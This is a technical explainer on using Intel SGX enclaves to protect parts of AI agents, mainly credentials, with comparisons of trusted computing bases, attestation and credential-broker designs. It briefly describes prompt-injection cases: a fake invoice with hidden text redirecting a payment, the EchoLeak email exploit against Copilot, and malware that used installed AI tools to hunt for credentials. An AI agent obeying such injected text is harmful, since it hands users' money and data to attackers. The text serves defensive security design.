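# Intel SGX for protecting parts of AI agents, and its limits for running whole agents

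## What an SGX enclave is and which parts of an agent it could hold

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program keep some of its code and data in a protected region of memory called an enclave. The processor encrypts the region and prevents all other software on the machine from reading or altering it, including the operating system and the hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, is one of several kinds of trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for hardware-protected places to run code in this way. People mostly want a TEE when they run programs on someone else's computer. A bank that rents a cloud server can encrypt its files on disk and its traffic on the network, but a program has to decrypt the data to work on them. Without a TEE, whoever runs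 the server can read the data at that point. Protecting data while a program is using them is called confidential computing.

SGX enclaves have a new use in AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls outside tools and acts on the results with little supervision, collecting passwords and private correspondence as it works. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six hardware platforms for running agents. It recommends SGX for credentials, prompt handling, embedding layers and some memory management, but describes it as cumbersome for a whole agent.

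### An example agent and its adversary

For example, an agent might manage one person's email from a rented server. It reads the inbox and holds access tokens (strings of characters that let anyone who has them use an account without a password) for the user's calendar and a payment service. It calls a language model on a GPU and runs tools that search old email, make calendar entries and pay bills.

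Suppose a plumber's invoice arrives by email and the user types "pay this and note the next visit". The agent's software builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the request and the email text, then splits it into tokens (word fragments, unrelated to access tokens). The model's embedding layer, essentially a large table, turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through the model's layers as hidden states, while the GPU keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The model then outputs text that the software reads as a tool call to pay a given sum to a given account. The software attaches the payment access token and sends the request.

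| Part | In the mail agent | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | Standing instructions, the user's request, text of mails | Server memory, then GPU memory |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training, embedding table included | Disk, then GPU memory |
| Hidden states | Vectors on their way through the model | GPU memory |
| KV cache | Intermediate results for the conversation so far | GPU memory |
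| Stored memory | Notes on past requests, a searchable index of old mail | Disk and server memory |
| Credentials | Access tokens for calendar and payments | Server memory |
| Tool calls | "Pay this sum to this account", and the reply | Server memory, then the network |

The most important adversary here is the infrastructure operator, meaning whoever controls the host machine, its operating system and its hypervisor. That could be a dishonest employee of the cloud company or an intruder who has taken over its management systems. On an ordinary server, the operator can read every row of the table. Forough and colleagues assume an operator who can also alter unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, copy storage and decide when each program runs. An encrypted connection to the payment service does not help much, because the agent's process has to hold both the access token and the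 connection's keys in memory, and an operator who copies the token can use it without the agent. Prompt filters and software sandboxes do not help either, since they run on top of the layers that the operator controls.

Hidden states and the KV cache encode the conversation, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Forough and colleagues point to LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one tenant of a shared GPU reconstruct another tenant's conversation from data left in the GPU's memory. They rank adversaries from weakest to strongest as outsiders who send the agent malicious content, other tenants on the same hardware, the operator, and fellow agents that have turned malicious. Trusted hardware is mainly meant to protect against the operator, and it gives partial protection against other tenants.

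### How an enclave works

An SGX processor reserves a part of physical memory that only enclave code can reach. This memory includes the enclave page cache (EPC), which holds the contents of enclaves in 4 KB pages. Costan and Devadas explain in *Intel SGX Explained* that the untrusted operating system decides which pages go to which enclave, while the processor records each page's owner so that no page belongs to two enclaves. The processor also blocks reads of this memory by the operating system, the hypervisor and any device that accesses memory directly.

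To create an enclave, the operating system has the processor copy code and initial data, page by page, from ordinary memory into the EPC. The operator can see everything copied this way, so an enclave starts without secrets. The program file for the mail agent's enclave can contain the code that uses an access token, but not the token itself.

The processor measures an enclave's pages as they are loaded. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), Intel's own account of the design, defines two identities for an enclave. MRENCLAVE is a SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint, of a log that records each page's contents, position and security flags. Changing one byte of code or the order of two pages changes the digest. MRSIGNER is a digest of the public key of whoever signed the enclave, normally its developer. Before the enclave can run,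 the processor checks the signature and compares the signed measurement with the one it has just computed. If they match, the processor permanently prevents more pages from being loaded this way.

A program can enter an enclave only through special instructions that lead to entry points fixed by the developer. Code inside runs with the privileges of an ordinary application and cannot call the operating system directly. To read a file or send a network packet, it has to leave the enclave, pass the request to untrusted code, and re-enter. Interrupts and faults, such as a timer firing or a missing page, also force it out. The processor then saves its registers inside the enclave, overwrites them with dummy values, and jumps to a fixed instruction outside before the operating system handles the event. Each switch in or out is called an enclave transition. The operator can therefore stop and restart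 an enclave at will and see when it is entered and exited, but cannot see what was in the registers. The operator can also move enclave pages to ordinary memory when the EPC fills up. The processor encrypts these pages when they leave and checks that they are intact and up to date when they return.

Before relying on any of this, a remote user needs a way to tell a real enclave from a program imitating one. Remote attestation provides a signed hardware report that lets the user check which code is running in a trusted environment before sending it secrets. Suppose the mail user's employer keeps the payment access token on its own key server. The exchange would follow these steps, based on the procedure Anati and colleagues describe.

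1. The key server sends a challenge that contains a random number, so that a recording of an old answer will not do.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It computes a digest of the public key and its reply to the challenge, and passes the digest to the processor.
3. The processor issues a report with MRENCLAVE, MRSIGNER, the security level of the hardware and the digest. It adds an authentication code that only one chosen enclave on the same machine can verify.
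4. That chosen enclave is Intel's quoting enclave. It verifies the code and replaces it with a digital signature that outsiders can check. The signed result is a quote.
5. Untrusted software carries the quote to the key server. It can lose the quote but cannot change it unnoticed.
6. The key server checks the signature, compares MRENCLAVE with the build it expects, and confirms that the digest matches the public key and the challenge. It then encrypts the access token with that public key. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

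The operator can still load other software into an enclave, but that software will have the wrong measurement, so the key server will send it nothing.

The quoting enclave in the 2013 design signed with EPID, a group signature scheme that hides which machine produced a signature, but support for Intel's EPID attestation service ended in April 2025. Current servers use ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm. A verifier can also use the quote to check whether the machine has Intel's latest security fixes, but the result depends on which reference data the verifier requests. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier that requests "early" reference data gets it on the day Intel discloses a flaw, while one that keeps the standard setting gets it twelve months later. A key server on the standard setting may therefore keep trusting a vulnerable machine for up to a year after the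 flaw is disclosed.

When the enclave's process ends, its memory is lost, including the access token. To preserve data, the enclave can seal it, which means encrypting it with a key bound to the processor and to the enclave's identity, and storing the result outside. The developer must choose between two identities, MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER. A key derived from MRENCLAVE works only for exactly the same build, so after every software update the mail agent cannot read its sealed access tokens and the key server must deliver them again. This may be the right choice for credentials. Anati and colleagues give the example of a build with a security hole, after which the provider would rather revoke the old credential and issue a new one. A key derived from MRSIGNER lets later builds from the same developer read what earlier ones stored, and a version number prevents earlier builds from reading later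 data.

Neither kind of key lets the enclave check whether a sealed file is the newest version. If the mail agent seals a list of the invoices it has paid, the operator can replace it with last week's list, and the enclave will decrypt the old list without an error. Protecting against this requires an additional mechanism, such as a hardware counter that only goes up.

### Two larger protected environments

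A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine protected from its host. The protection covers the guest operating system and everything that runs on it, so existing software can run largely unchanged. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which Intel has built into every Xeon generation from the 4th on, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both support remote attestation, but with either one the user has to trust far more software than with an enclave.

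In a GPU trusted environment, the GPU shields its memory from the host, proves its identity and exchanges encrypted data with a protected environment on the CPU. NVIDIA's H100 supports this. Omega, which Forough and colleagues count among the more complete confidential runtimes for agents, combines a GPU trusted environment with an AMD confidential virtual machine rather than SGX.

### Where SGX is available

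SGX began in ordinary desktop and laptop chips. Intel changed course in 2021 and dropped it from them, starting with 11th-generation Core processors, while keeping it in its Xeon server line. Intel's guidance still covers a few old client families, mostly 10th-generation Core, but its list of SGX processors includes only Xeons. An agent developer can no longer count on the user's laptop supporting enclaves.

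SGX is still available on server processors, and Intel has said that it has no plans to deprecate it on the Xeon Scalable processors that support it. Xeon 6+, the newest server line, has both SGX and TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ ‘Clearwater Forest’ puts 18A in the data center*. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) gives its launch date as 1 June 2026. The next generation, Diamond Rapids, is due in 2027, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

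Intel keeps shipping SGX in new processors, but Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has stopped expanding its enclave service and is putting new capacity into confidential virtual machines. Microsoft set 30 June 2026 as the retirement date for its older SGX machines, the DCsv2 series. According to its migration guide, customers who want to keep using enclaves can move to the DCdsv3 series, available in 22 regions, but Microsoft will not offer any of its SGX machines in new regions. Microsoft's overview of these machines gives no retirement date for DCsv3 or DCdsv3, but both run on 3rd-generation Xeons. The newest machines in the same family are confidential virtual machines. Some of those run on 5th-generation Xeons, which also have SGX, but Microsoft offers them for TDX.

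### What no enclave prevents

An enclave does not stop prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. If the plumber's invoice is a fake that includes an instruction in white type to pay a different account, and the agent follows it, the money goes to the thief. This can happen even though the enclave runs exactly the code that the key server approved, attestation succeeds, the operator learns nothing, and the access token never leaves protected memory.

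This danger is real for mail agents. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email made Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. They attribute the problem to how agents choose actions. In a conventional service, fixed code determines what happens and the data cannot change that code, whereas an agent's model chooses actions based on the text it processes. SGX can verify the agent's code, but not whether the contents of an email should be trusted.

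A developer can put a rule inside the enclave, such as requiring the user's confirmation for any payment to a new account, and SGX will keep the operator from removing it. But the rule itself is what limits a thief, so the developer has to think of it beforehand. Enclaves also can't protect against a model that somebody poisoned before the developer loaded it, or stop an operator from switching the machine off.

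### The argument for parts and against wholes

Forough and colleagues make their case about SGX in a single paragraph, without measurements. Written out with its premises apart, it comes to this:

1. A small trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, is safer than a large one, and an enclave's is small.
2. An agent's sensitive parts are small and separable from the rest.
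3. Enclave memory is scarce.
4. Enclave transitions are costly.
5. GPUs lie outside the enclave.

Therefore SGX fits parts of an agent and does not fit whole agents.

The claim that SGX suits parts of an agent rests on premises 1 and 2, and neither is obvious. Even a small TCB includes the processor. Costan and Devadas, who studied the first version of SGX, concluded that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on it for remote computation. And if an agent's secrets are spread throughout it and can't be separated out, a small enclave protects very little.

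Premises 3 to 5 support the claim about whole agents, but premise 5 is the most durable. How scarce memory is and how slow transitions are depend on the processor and on how a developer writes the software. Microsoft, for example, reports that protected memory grew 1,500 times from its DCsv2 to its DCsv3 machines. The GPU is outside the enclave by design, and adding enclave memory does not change that. For an agent that runs its own model on a GPU, premise 5 is therefore enough to show that SGX alone cannot cover the whole agent. But many agents call a model that another company hosts. If the mail agent did so, its own server would run only an ordinary program that uses no GPU, and the case against putting that whole program in an enclave would rest only on memory and transitions.

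Premise 5 also raises a problem for premise 2. The payment access token goes from the enclave to the payment service without reaching the GPU, so it is fully separable. A prompt, however, has to be processed by the model. If the enclave passes the user's mail to an unprotected GPU, the operator can read it there, even if the enclave protected it until then. Whether prompt handling is separable therefore depends on what the enclave or the GPU can do to protect the text after it leaves the enclave.

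## What has to be trusted: a small enclave, a library operating system or a whole virtual machine

The case for SGX starts from premise 1, that a small trusted computing base (TCB) is safer than a large one and that an enclave's TCB is small. A TCB is always defined for a particular security claim. For the claim that the operator cannot learn the mail agent's payment access token, the TCB includes the agent's calendar tool if the tool runs in the same enclave as the token, but not if the same code runs in an ordinary process outside the enclave.

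*MicroHasTEE* (2026), which describes how to run protected Haskell programs on microcontrollers, makes the usual argument that a trusted computing base (TCB) should be small because more code typically means more bugs. It also includes the compiler, the C library, the linker and the assembler in the TCB, since a faulty compiler can turn correct code into an unsafe program. TCB counts for SGX and for confidential virtual machines mostly leave out the compiler, which all of these systems need anyway.

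*Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) lists the trusted computing base (TCB) of an SGX enclave as the processor package with its memory encryption engine, the low-level code inside the processor, a few service enclaves such as Intel's quoting enclave, and the code in the enclave itself. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) adds that SGX relies on a significant amount of microcode, the processor's internal program. Intel doesn't publish this code, so outsiders can't measure its size. Developers can neither inspect nor shrink the parts of the TCB beneath their own code, so an enclave described as "small" is small only in the code they add.

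A TCB's attack surface is the set of places where an adversary can feed something into the TCB. The attack surface can shrink a lot while the TCB stays almost the same size. *Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis et al., 2024) reports both measures for several operating system kernels. A standard Ubuntu kernel has about 2,048,000 lines of compiled code, and a code-analysis tool estimated that it loads data from the host in 15,628 places while running. A version with patches and settings for Intel TDX has 2,046,000 lines and 1,098 such places, about a fourteenth as many.

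How much an adversary gains by breaking in depends on the secrets inside, which neither number measures. If an enclave holds only the payment token, a successful attack exposes that token, but if it holds the whole agent, the same attack also exposes the mail, the notes and every other credential.

### Three ways to hold the same function

A fair comparison keeps the function the same and changes only what surrounds it. Suppose the payment service accepts short-lived access tokens signed with a secret key, and a routine of about 3,000 lines of code checks each payment request and signs a token for it.

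With Intel's software development kit, the developer splits the program by hand, putting the routine and its key in the enclave and leaving the rest of the agent outside. The developer lists every enclave function that outside code may call and every outside function that the enclave may call. A tool in the kit then generates the code that copies arguments across the boundary.

A library operating system is a layer that lets largely unmodified programs run inside an enclave. Programs ask the operating system for files, memory and network connections through system calls, which enclave code cannot make. Gramine reimplements these calls in a library inside the enclave. The library handles some calls itself and passes the others to the host through fewer than 50 simpler operations, checking the replies. The developer supplies a manifest, a signed file that lists digests of the program's files.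 Kowalczyk, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, who develop Gramine, write in *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine* that it covers about 170 of roughly 360 Linux system calls, and that Germany's health ministry uses an IBM prescription-tracking system that relies on it. Occlum is a similar system written in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. SCONE, a closed-source product, works at the level of the C library instead of the system call, so the developer has to compile the program for it.

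In a confidential virtual machine, the developer installs the routine on Linux, as on any rented server. The TCB then includes the routine, the guest kernel, the firmware that starts the kernel and the system's background services.

Line counts have been published for the software underneath the routine in each case. *Dynamic Binary Translation for SGX Enclaves* (2021) gives them for Intel's kit. *Graphene-SGX* (Tsai, Porter and Vij) gives them for library operating systems and similar layers, including Gramine, then called Graphene. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) gives them for the parts of confidential virtual machines that run Linux 6.8.

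| Arrangement | Software counted | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-partitioned enclave | Intel's development kit | 110,848 | *Dynamic Binary Translation for SGX Enclaves* |
| | Intel's accompanying platform software | 37,080 | same |
| Layer inside an enclave, without C library | Panoply, a thin layer | 20,000 | Tsai and colleagues |
| | Graphene (now Gramine) | 53,000 | same |
| | SCONE | 97,000 | same |
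| Virtual machine with Intel TDX | Linux kernel | 2,304,000 | Misono and colleagues |
| | Guest firmware | 764,000 | same |
| | Intel's TDX module | 45,000 | same |
| Virtual machine with AMD SEV-SNP | Linux kernel | 2,307,000 | same |
| | Guest firmware | 206,000 | same |
| | AMD's security firmware | 29,000 | same |
| TDX virtual machine without Linux | Gramine-TDX, without guest firmware | 57,000 | Kuvaiskii and colleagues |

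These counts cover slightly different things. The figure for Intel's kit comes from a system that trusted the whole kit, and an enclave that uses only a few of its libraries contains less code. The figures for virtual machines exclude the programs that run above the kernel. Even so, the counted parts of a Linux virtual machine total 2.5 to 3.1 million lines, at least seventeen times as many as Intel's kit and platform software together.

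The difference in TCB size is much less clear between the different kinds of enclave. Earlier papers claimed that a library operating system multiplies the TCB by five, or even by a hundred. Tsai and colleagues, who built Graphene and so had an interest in the answer, replied that much of the difference came from incidental choices, such as which C library each system used. They argue that a library operating system and a thinner layer end up similar in size once both offer what the program needs. That seems right for a program that needs files, threads and a network. The signing routine needs almost none of these, so a developer who splits it off by hand can leave out most of the code that supports them.

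Gramine-TDX shows that a virtual machine can run without a kernel of two million lines. But it runs only single-process programs and gives them no GPU access, so it suits an agent that calls a hosted model better than one that runs its own.

### From a signing routine to a Python agent

If the application has *A* lines, the counted software comes to 53,000 + *A* lines on Gramine and 3,113,000 + *A* lines in a TDX virtual machine with Linux. The signing routine has 3,000 lines, so the totals are 56,000 and 3,116,000, which makes the virtual machine's TCB about 56 times as large.

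If the developer moves the whole mail agent into the enclave, the enclave must hold a Python interpreter, machine-learning libraries, and plug-ins that read calendars and open attachments. This is feasible. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 language models with Python, PyTorch and a large model library on Gramine in SGX, and also in a TDX virtual machine. But all the code in the enclave becomes part of the TCB. If the agent's code comes to two million lines (an assumed figure), the TCB is 2,053,000 lines with Gramine and 5,113,000 with a virtual machine, and the ratio between them falls from 56 to 2.5. At ten million lines, the ratio is 1.3.

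Compared with the virtual machine, the enclave removes 3,060,000 lines from the code that has to be trusted, however large the agent is, but this reduces the risk less as the agent grows. Suppose for illustration that exploitable bugs occur at random, at a rate of one per million lines. The chance of at least one bug in *N* million lines is then 1 − e^(−*N*). For the signing routine, that chance is 5% on Gramine and 96% in the virtual machine, while for the two-million-line agent it is 87% and 99%. Real bugs do not spread evenly, and an adversary can reach only some of them, so the percentages themselves mean little. Still, the calculation shows why premise 1 strongly supports putting the signing routine in an enclave but only weakly supports putting the whole agent there.

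All the code in an SGX enclave runs at a single privilege level, and the hardware does not separate one part from another. In a large enclave, a flaw in the plug-in that opens attachments can therefore expose the signing key. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (Kariuki, Dong and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a library operating system cannot robustly protect its own secrets from a buggy program in the same enclave. Occlum used to separate programs inside one enclave with a processor feature called MPX, but *Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Containers* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it dropped this protection after Intel deprecated MPX.

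A Linux kernel in a confidential virtual machine can run the plug-in as a separate process with no access to the key. The virtual machine may therefore protect the key better against a faulty plug-in, even though its TCB is larger. Gramine can also run separate processes in separate enclaves, but then the developer again has to partition the agent, this time into processes.

### Hostile answers from the operating system

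An enclave still relies on the operating system even when the operating system is outside the TCB. Suppose the enclave asks the operating system for memory to hold an invoice. The operating system should return the address of an unused area, but a hostile one can return an address inside the enclave, where the routine keeps its list of approved payees. If the routine does not check the address, it copies the invoice over the list, and whoever wrote the invoice can then choose who gets paid. Security researchers call this an Iago attack. Without reading the enclave's memory, the operating system returns false results that cause the enclave to corrupt its own data.

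The requests that a library operating system makes to the host determine how much of this it can prevent. Tsai and colleagues classified the 28 kinds of request that a Graphene enclave made. The enclave could check the host's behaviour for 18 of them, and 6 more were harmless. Two let the host stall the program, and the last two, which concerned files and directories, were open to attack.

The checks can also be wrong. In *A Tale of Two Worlds*, Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues (2019) manually reviewed the code that shields enclaves from the outside in eight open-source systems, six of them for SGX. Even assuming that the application inside had no memory errors, they found 35 flaws, with at least one in every system, including Intel's development kit, Graphene and Microsoft's Open Enclave. One research system, SGX-LKL, did not clear the processor's registers when it left the enclave, and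 the team read encryption keys out of them.

One such oversight in Intel's kit involved a single processor flag. On Intel-compatible processors, this flag determines whether instructions for copying or clearing a block of memory work forwards or backwards, and compilers assume forwards. The kit did not reset the flag on entry to the enclave, so the host could set it to backwards just before the call. Code generated by the kit then cleared the memory in front of a new output buffer instead of the buffer itself, and copied the buffer out of the enclave along with any secrets that earlier work had left there. This could happen even if the developer of the signing routine had made no mistakes.

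Intel, Microsoft and the other maintainers acknowledged the flaws, and many issued patches, but more were found later. *Ramming Enclave Gates*, by Van Bulck and Alder, raised the count to over 40. Liu and colleagues then automated the search with a two-part tool. One part issues system calls from inside the protected environment, and the other, in the host's operating system, records what reaches the host. They tested Gramine, Occlum, a similar system called Mystikos and one system based on confidential virtual machines, and found 12 new bugs.

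Confidential virtual machines are also vulnerable to attacks by their hosts. Misono and colleagues collected 58 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in AMD's and Intel's technologies up to June 2024, and in 47 of them the host attacks the guest. They attribute 29 of those 47 to software bugs in firmware and only 6 to bugs in the kernel, although the kernel is far larger. Their search covered only entries that mention the technologies by name, so it missed ordinary Linux bugs that an attacker could use over the network. For the vulnerabilities they did find, a component's exposure to the host seems to matter at least as much as its size.

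A developer can make an enclave's interface very narrow. The signing routine needs only one entry point, which takes a fixed-length request and returns a signature, and it never has to call the host for memory or files. A reviewer can check every input to such an enclave. The Python agent opens files, starts threads and connects to several servers, so its enclave needs a much wider interface whatever layer it runs on.

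Memory-safe languages are another partial remedy. Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that let a bad address or length corrupt memory. But Van Bulck and colleagues also found a weakness in a Rust-based enclave system, which led to a fix in the Rust compiler. A safe language cannot check the hand-written assembly that runs on entry to the enclave, before any Rust code starts. It also does little for a Python agent whose libraries contain large amounts of C and C++.

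A narrow interface also requires someone to split the program well. Liu and colleagues describe partitioning as technically complex and labour-intensive. Research tools such as Glamdring can divide a C program automatically, but the developer still has to mark which data need protection, and Glamdring's public code has not been updated recently. If the developer marks a signing key but overlooks a log file that contains a copy of it, the enclave does not keep the key secret. Running the whole program under protection avoids that mistake but creates other work. Chrapek and colleagues ran into system calls that Gramine did not fully support, and found TDX considerably easier to use for complex programs.

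### What a measurement shows

Attestation does not make up for a large TCB, because the quote identifies every page the processor loaded but does not show whether the code is any good. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) note in *AMD SEV-SNP* that hardware will correctly measure and report a system image with a backdoor in it, and the verifier will see nothing unusual. The same is true of SGX, so if the mail agent's build contains a flaw, the quote is still valid. The processor also fixes MRENCLAVE before the enclave starts, so the value does not change if an adversary later takes control of the enclave.

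It also matters which code the measurement covers. Haven, an early library operating system for SGX, had the same measurement whatever program it ran, so a quote could show that Haven was running but not which application. Gramine includes the manifest in the measurement, and the manifest contains digests of the program's files. If someone changes the agent's main script, either they also update its digest in the manifest, which changes the measurement, or the script fails the check Gramine makes before opening it.

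But a manifest can also list files and folders that the program may open without a check. If a developer lists the plug-in folder this way so that users can add tools without a new build, the operator can put their own plug-in there. The agent loads it, but MRENCLAVE stays the same, so the key server sends the payment token to an enclave running the operator's code. To prevent this, the key server's owner has to read the manifest as well as compare the digest. Liu and colleagues point out that the chain of trust in a confidential virtual machine reaches only to the initial system image, which makes it harder to verify the application that runs on top.

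The usual way to show which source code a digest stands for is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same bytes. An outside reviewer can then calculate MRENCLAVE and confirm that it matches the source they have read. The user no longer has to trust the developer's build machine, though the compiler stays in the TCB. This helps less when the source is too long to review. A reviewer can read a 3,000-line signing routine and tell the key server's owner what the code behind the approved digest does. A reproducible build of the Python agent would identify its millions of lines just as exactly, but no reviewer could vouch for more than a fraction of them.

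## Keeping an agent's credentials in an enclave

Credentials are the strongest support for premise 2, that an agent's sensitive parts are small and separable from the rest. The mail agent's payment token takes up a few kilobytes at most, and the language model never needs access to it. Yet many agents keep their tokens in files or settings that any program on the machine can read. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by having the AI tools installed there search for them.

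The alternative is a credential broker, a separate program that holds the token and makes the payment for the agent. If the broker runs in an enclave, neither the agent nor the operator can access the token.

### From the user's device to the payment service

For the mail agent, the design works like this:

1. The user's phone or laptop requests a quote from the enclave and checks that MRENCLAVE matches the published build of the broker. The device needs no SGX of its own, because it only verifies a signature.
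2. The device sends the token and a policy over an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. If the channel ended in a web server on the host, the operator could read the token as it arrived.
3. The enclave seals the token and the policy, and the host stores the encrypted file.
4. When the plumber's invoice arrives, the model outputs a tool call to pay €180 to a certain account. The agent's software passes the amount and the account number to the enclave. It has no token to pass.
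5. The enclave compares the request with the policy, which might allow at most €200 per payment and €500 per week, and only to accounts the user has approved.
6. If the request passes, the enclave opens its own encrypted connection to the payment service and attaches the token. It checks the service's certificate against a list built into its measured code, since otherwise the host could pose as the payment service and collect the token.
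7. The enclave reads the reply and gives the agent the result.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, warns in its *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* that protocols combining attestation with TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, vary a lot in quality. Some have known flaws that let an attacker replay or relay messages. The device therefore has to check that the quote belongs to the connection it is using. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AEGIS, a protected relay between agents and model providers, does this. A small program on the client's side sends nothing until it has confirmed that the quote contains a digest of the live connection's certificate. This check fails against an attacker who has extracted a processor's attestation keys and can forge quotes.

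### DelegaTEE

*DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) implements almost this design on SGX, but for people instead of agents. An account owner gives an enclave the password and a policy, and another person then uses the account through the enclave without learning the password. The prototype handled email, PayPal, card payments and general website access, and the team used it to buy a real item online. An agent can replace the second person with little change to the design.

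Measurements of the PayPal enclave show why the job suits SGX. The enclave contains about 2,600 lines of its own code and 51,000 lines of an existing TLS library, which the broker needs to communicate over the network. The total is some 18 times the size of the 3,000-line signing routine, but a reviewer who accepts the library has only 2,600 lines left to read. The enclave has one entry point and ten outward calls, all of which serve the network connection.

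Running the TLS library inside SGX raised the time to set up an encrypted connection from 57 to 105 milliseconds. Fetching an inbox took 1.12 seconds directly, 1.19 seconds through the mail enclave, and 1.45 seconds when another enclave checked the user's login first. The relative slowdown was greater for small web pages, which took 64 milliseconds instead of 5. The delay would matter little to an agent paying a bill, because it spends most of its time waiting for the payment service.

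The harder problem was the variety of online services. The team needed a separate module for each service and found no general one that worked. They kept JavaScript out of the enclave because an interpreter would have enlarged the TCB and run unmeasured scripts. Instead, they used PayPal's fallback pages for browsers without JavaScript. Some services require a code sent by phone, which the enclave can't supply, and others treat a login from an unfamiliar location as fraud.

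An agent that uses official APIs and access tokens avoids some of these obstacles but still needs a module for each service. Each new service requires new enclave code, which changes MRENCLAVE, so the user's device may have to deliver the tokens again. The design therefore suits an agent with a few important accounts better than one that adds new tools every week, and it is least suited to an agent that works through a web browser.

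### Key services and agent brokers in use today

Microsoft already sells a key-management service that relies on SGX. According to Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM*, the service keeps customers' root keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys. SGX enclaves in front of the HSMs handle encrypted connections, requests and access rules, so that Microsoft's staff cannot access the keys. Each customer has three enclaves on servers in different racks. Each enclave seals its secrets to its own processor, so a replacement for a failed server has to fetch them from a surviving enclave over an attested connection. The mail agent doesn't need such copies, because the user's device can resend the token. Fortanix sells a key manager that can also run on Azure's SGX machines.

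These services are similar to the mail agent's broker but check less. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes rules for who may perform each cryptographic operation. A payment broker must also check amounts and payees.

Several brokers made for agents in 2026 are ordinary software. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on AI agents in healthcare, describes keeping all credentials in a container next to the agent's own. NVIDIA's tool adds the real key on the host, outside the agent's sandbox, according to the company's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API*. Infisical's open-source broker, Agent Vault, attaches credentials at a proxy. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar vault sold by their own company, Corvic AI. These brokers keep credentials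 away from a misled agent, but software alone does not stop an operator from reading the broker's memory.

A broker also gathers many tokens in one place. A post on agentgateway (2026) about such proxies concedes that they only move the tokens, into a store that holds every user's. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, gives the example of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to model providers, in which attackers planted a credential stealer in March 2026. The wider campaign took credentials affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. Hartman rates a break-in at the component that handles real credentials as the only critical threat to the design, because that component must hold a credential in memory at least briefly. An enclave protects that memory from an attacker on the host, but not from a flaw in the broker's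 own code.

Hartman's draft compares brokers that make each call themselves, issue the agent a short-lived token, or hand over the real credential and revoke it afterwards. Hartman recommends short-lived tokens because the broker then doesn't have to handle every call. That is sensible if the main danger is a misled agent, but the operator can read the token in the agent's memory. Hartman ties each token to a private key so that a thief cannot use the token alone, but the agent holds that key too, and the operator can copy both. To protect the credential from the operator, the enclave has to make the call itself, as in the steps above. A developer could instead keep only the private key in the enclave and let the agent make the calls, but the operator would then see the payment details and the service's reply.

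Few of the 2026 designs that use protected hardware use SGX. AEGIS runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which despite its name is a small virtual machine isolated from its host. AEGIS protects the traffic between agent and model provider but leaves the provider's credentials on the untrusted host, so it would not work as a payment broker. Omega, the agent runtime built on an AMD confidential virtual machine, has its own policy engine. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design without a full implementation, grades hardware by how well it protects an agent's keys. Its examples for the highest grade are AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro and Arm's equivalent. That grade requires the hardware to isolate the agent's code as well as the keys, so a small SGX broker that guarded only the token would not qualify.

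| System | What it does | Where the credentials are | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DelegaTEE (2018) | Lets one person use another's account | SGX enclave | Matetic and colleagues |
| Azure Managed HSM | Stores and uses cryptographic keys | HSMs behind SGX enclaves | Microsoft |
| AEGIS (2026) | Relays traffic to model providers | Untrusted host; only the traffic is in a Nitro Enclave | Xie and colleagues |
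| Agent Authenticator (2026, design) | Signs an agent's requests | Security chip on a laptop, or a TEE in the cloud | Ganesan |
| Credential container (2026) | Adds keys to healthcare agents' requests | Ordinary container | *Caging the Agents* |
| OpenShell (2026) | Adds keys to a coding agent's requests | Ordinary host software | NVIDIA |

### Theft and misuse

A vault can protect a token from theft, but an agent can still misuse it. Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks on their vault, and code in the agent's sandbox found no credential in its settings, its files or its own outgoing requests. But they point out that an agent without any secret can still take harmful actions that its permissions allow. They used their own judgement to rate threats on a priority scale that runs to 25. The vault lowers the threat of someone finding a credential in the running program from 20 to 4, but it lowers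 the threat from a credential with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

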